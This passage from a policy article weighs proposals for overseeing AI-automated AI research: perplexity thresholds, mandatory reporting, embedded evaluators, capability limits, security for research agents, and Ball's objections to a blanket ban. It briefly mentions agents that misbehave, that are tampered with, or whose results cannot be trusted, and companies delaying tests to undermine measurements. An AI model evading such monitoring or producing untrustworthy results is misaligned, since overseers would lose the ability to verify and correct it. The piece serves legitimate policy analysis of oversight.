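A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7.0, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.81 gives a perplexity of 6.1. Companies need little compute to calculate perplexity, and outsiders could compare the results if every company used the same text and counted tokens the same way. But these figures describe the base model, before the later stages of training, so they would miss any improvement from those stages or from the software around the model. AI agents could be speeding up that part of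 the work the most.

None of these thresholds changes the pace by itself. If a company alone sets a threshold, checks whether it has been crossed and decides how to respond, outsiders get a useful disclosure at best, and the company could decide to carry on.

### What outsiders could require

Chan and colleagues would move part of the decision outside the companies. They argue that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover the use of AI for research inside a company or do not specify which indicators the company must report. They want policymakers to consider mandatory reports to governments and auditors. These would cover how a company divides its research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, what fraction of research contributions comes from AI, and how the company decides to expand internal use of a new model. Independent evaluators might test a model before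 staff could use it, or work inside the company permanently, as inspectors from the US nuclear regulator do at power plants.

Besides asking for information, governments could make continued development depend on adequate safety measures, or limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period. If the limit for a year equalled a company's former yearly gain, a company moving twice as fast would reach it after six months and then have to wait or put its staff on other work. The proposal also includes ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and tools to verify that companies and countries keep to an agreement.

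A capability limit would depend on reliable measurements, and a company could undermine those by delaying tests of its newest model. Embedded evaluators would make that harder. The power to slow research could also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government hold back every company except a favourite.

RAND's Sarma and colleagues are uncertain which future will arrive, so they look for policies that would work well in many of them. Their most distinctive concern is security. AI research agents already have the kind of access to a company's code, data and models that only trusted insiders used to have. Protecting those agents from tampering would be worthwhile even if AI never sped up research much. It would also support effective control, because a team that cannot trust its agents' results does not know what it is approving.

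AISI has so far chosen a lighter approach, voluntary standards. Its leaders said in their letter that they would soon publish drafts covering the monitoring of advanced models, the transparency of automated research and risk management. AISI explains in its primer that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do and to test safety measures, and that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation of models shapes the next. Voluntary standards can take effect sooner than laws and are easier to adapt, but they do not solve the competitive problem, since a company that ignores them may gain on those that follow them.

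All three groups want outsiders to see more of what happens inside the companies, but they differ, mainly over who should be able to act on that information. A government that waits for clear evidence of an explosion before drafting a law may be too late. If a bill takes 18 months to pass and research is moving at twice its old speed, the field will have made what used to be three years of progress by then. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare powers in advance and use them only if the evidence calls for it.

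Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a way to reduce the losses such powers would cause. If automated research crosses a dangerous threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Companies would lose less by complying because their researchers and chips would stay in use. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms. They want any measure to avoid penalising the more cautious companies and to avoid creating a regulator that could concentrate power.

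### The case against restricting all use of AI

Ball agrees that companies should never hand AI development over to AI, and supports laws to prevent it worldwide. He objects to treating every use of AI in AI research as a step towards that. He calls most of it "weak recursion" because people still direct the work.

He makes two main arguments against a ban on using AI to improve AI. First, a ban would sacrifice benefits. An AI that is better at designing chemicals could help someone make a weapon, but it could also produce new materials, and the same goes for biology and medicine. The weaknesses an AI finds in software were already there, and hostile governments may already know about them. Second, a ban would make AI less safe. Companies use AI to watch for misbehaving agents, defend their networks and study what happens inside neural networks, and a ban would take away many of the tools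 people need to keep control of AI.

The second part is hard to answer for anyone who wants a complete ban. A regulator could try to exempt safety research, but Ball notes that work on interpretability and alignment can also make models more capable, so companies would have an incentive to describe ordinary research as safety work.

His argument has less force against the proposals above, which would leave most uses of AI alone. Chan and colleagues want ways to limit sudden increases in automated research, and Fist and colleagues would act only beyond a threshold. Ball supports embedded evaluators, disclosure of serious incidents and audits of companies' safety practices. His remaining disagreement with Chan and colleagues is probably about whether a government should be able to slow research that people still direct. One reason to give governments that power is that people can lose the ability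 to review their AI's work long before they stop directing it.

Ball's own rule would also be hard to enforce, because someone would have to judge whether people at a company are in practical control of its research, and the organisation chart won't show that. Ball wrote in early 2026 that the automation of AI research would happen almost entirely out of public view. An evaluator working inside the company could at least ask when its staff last rejected a recommendation from their AI and what happened next.
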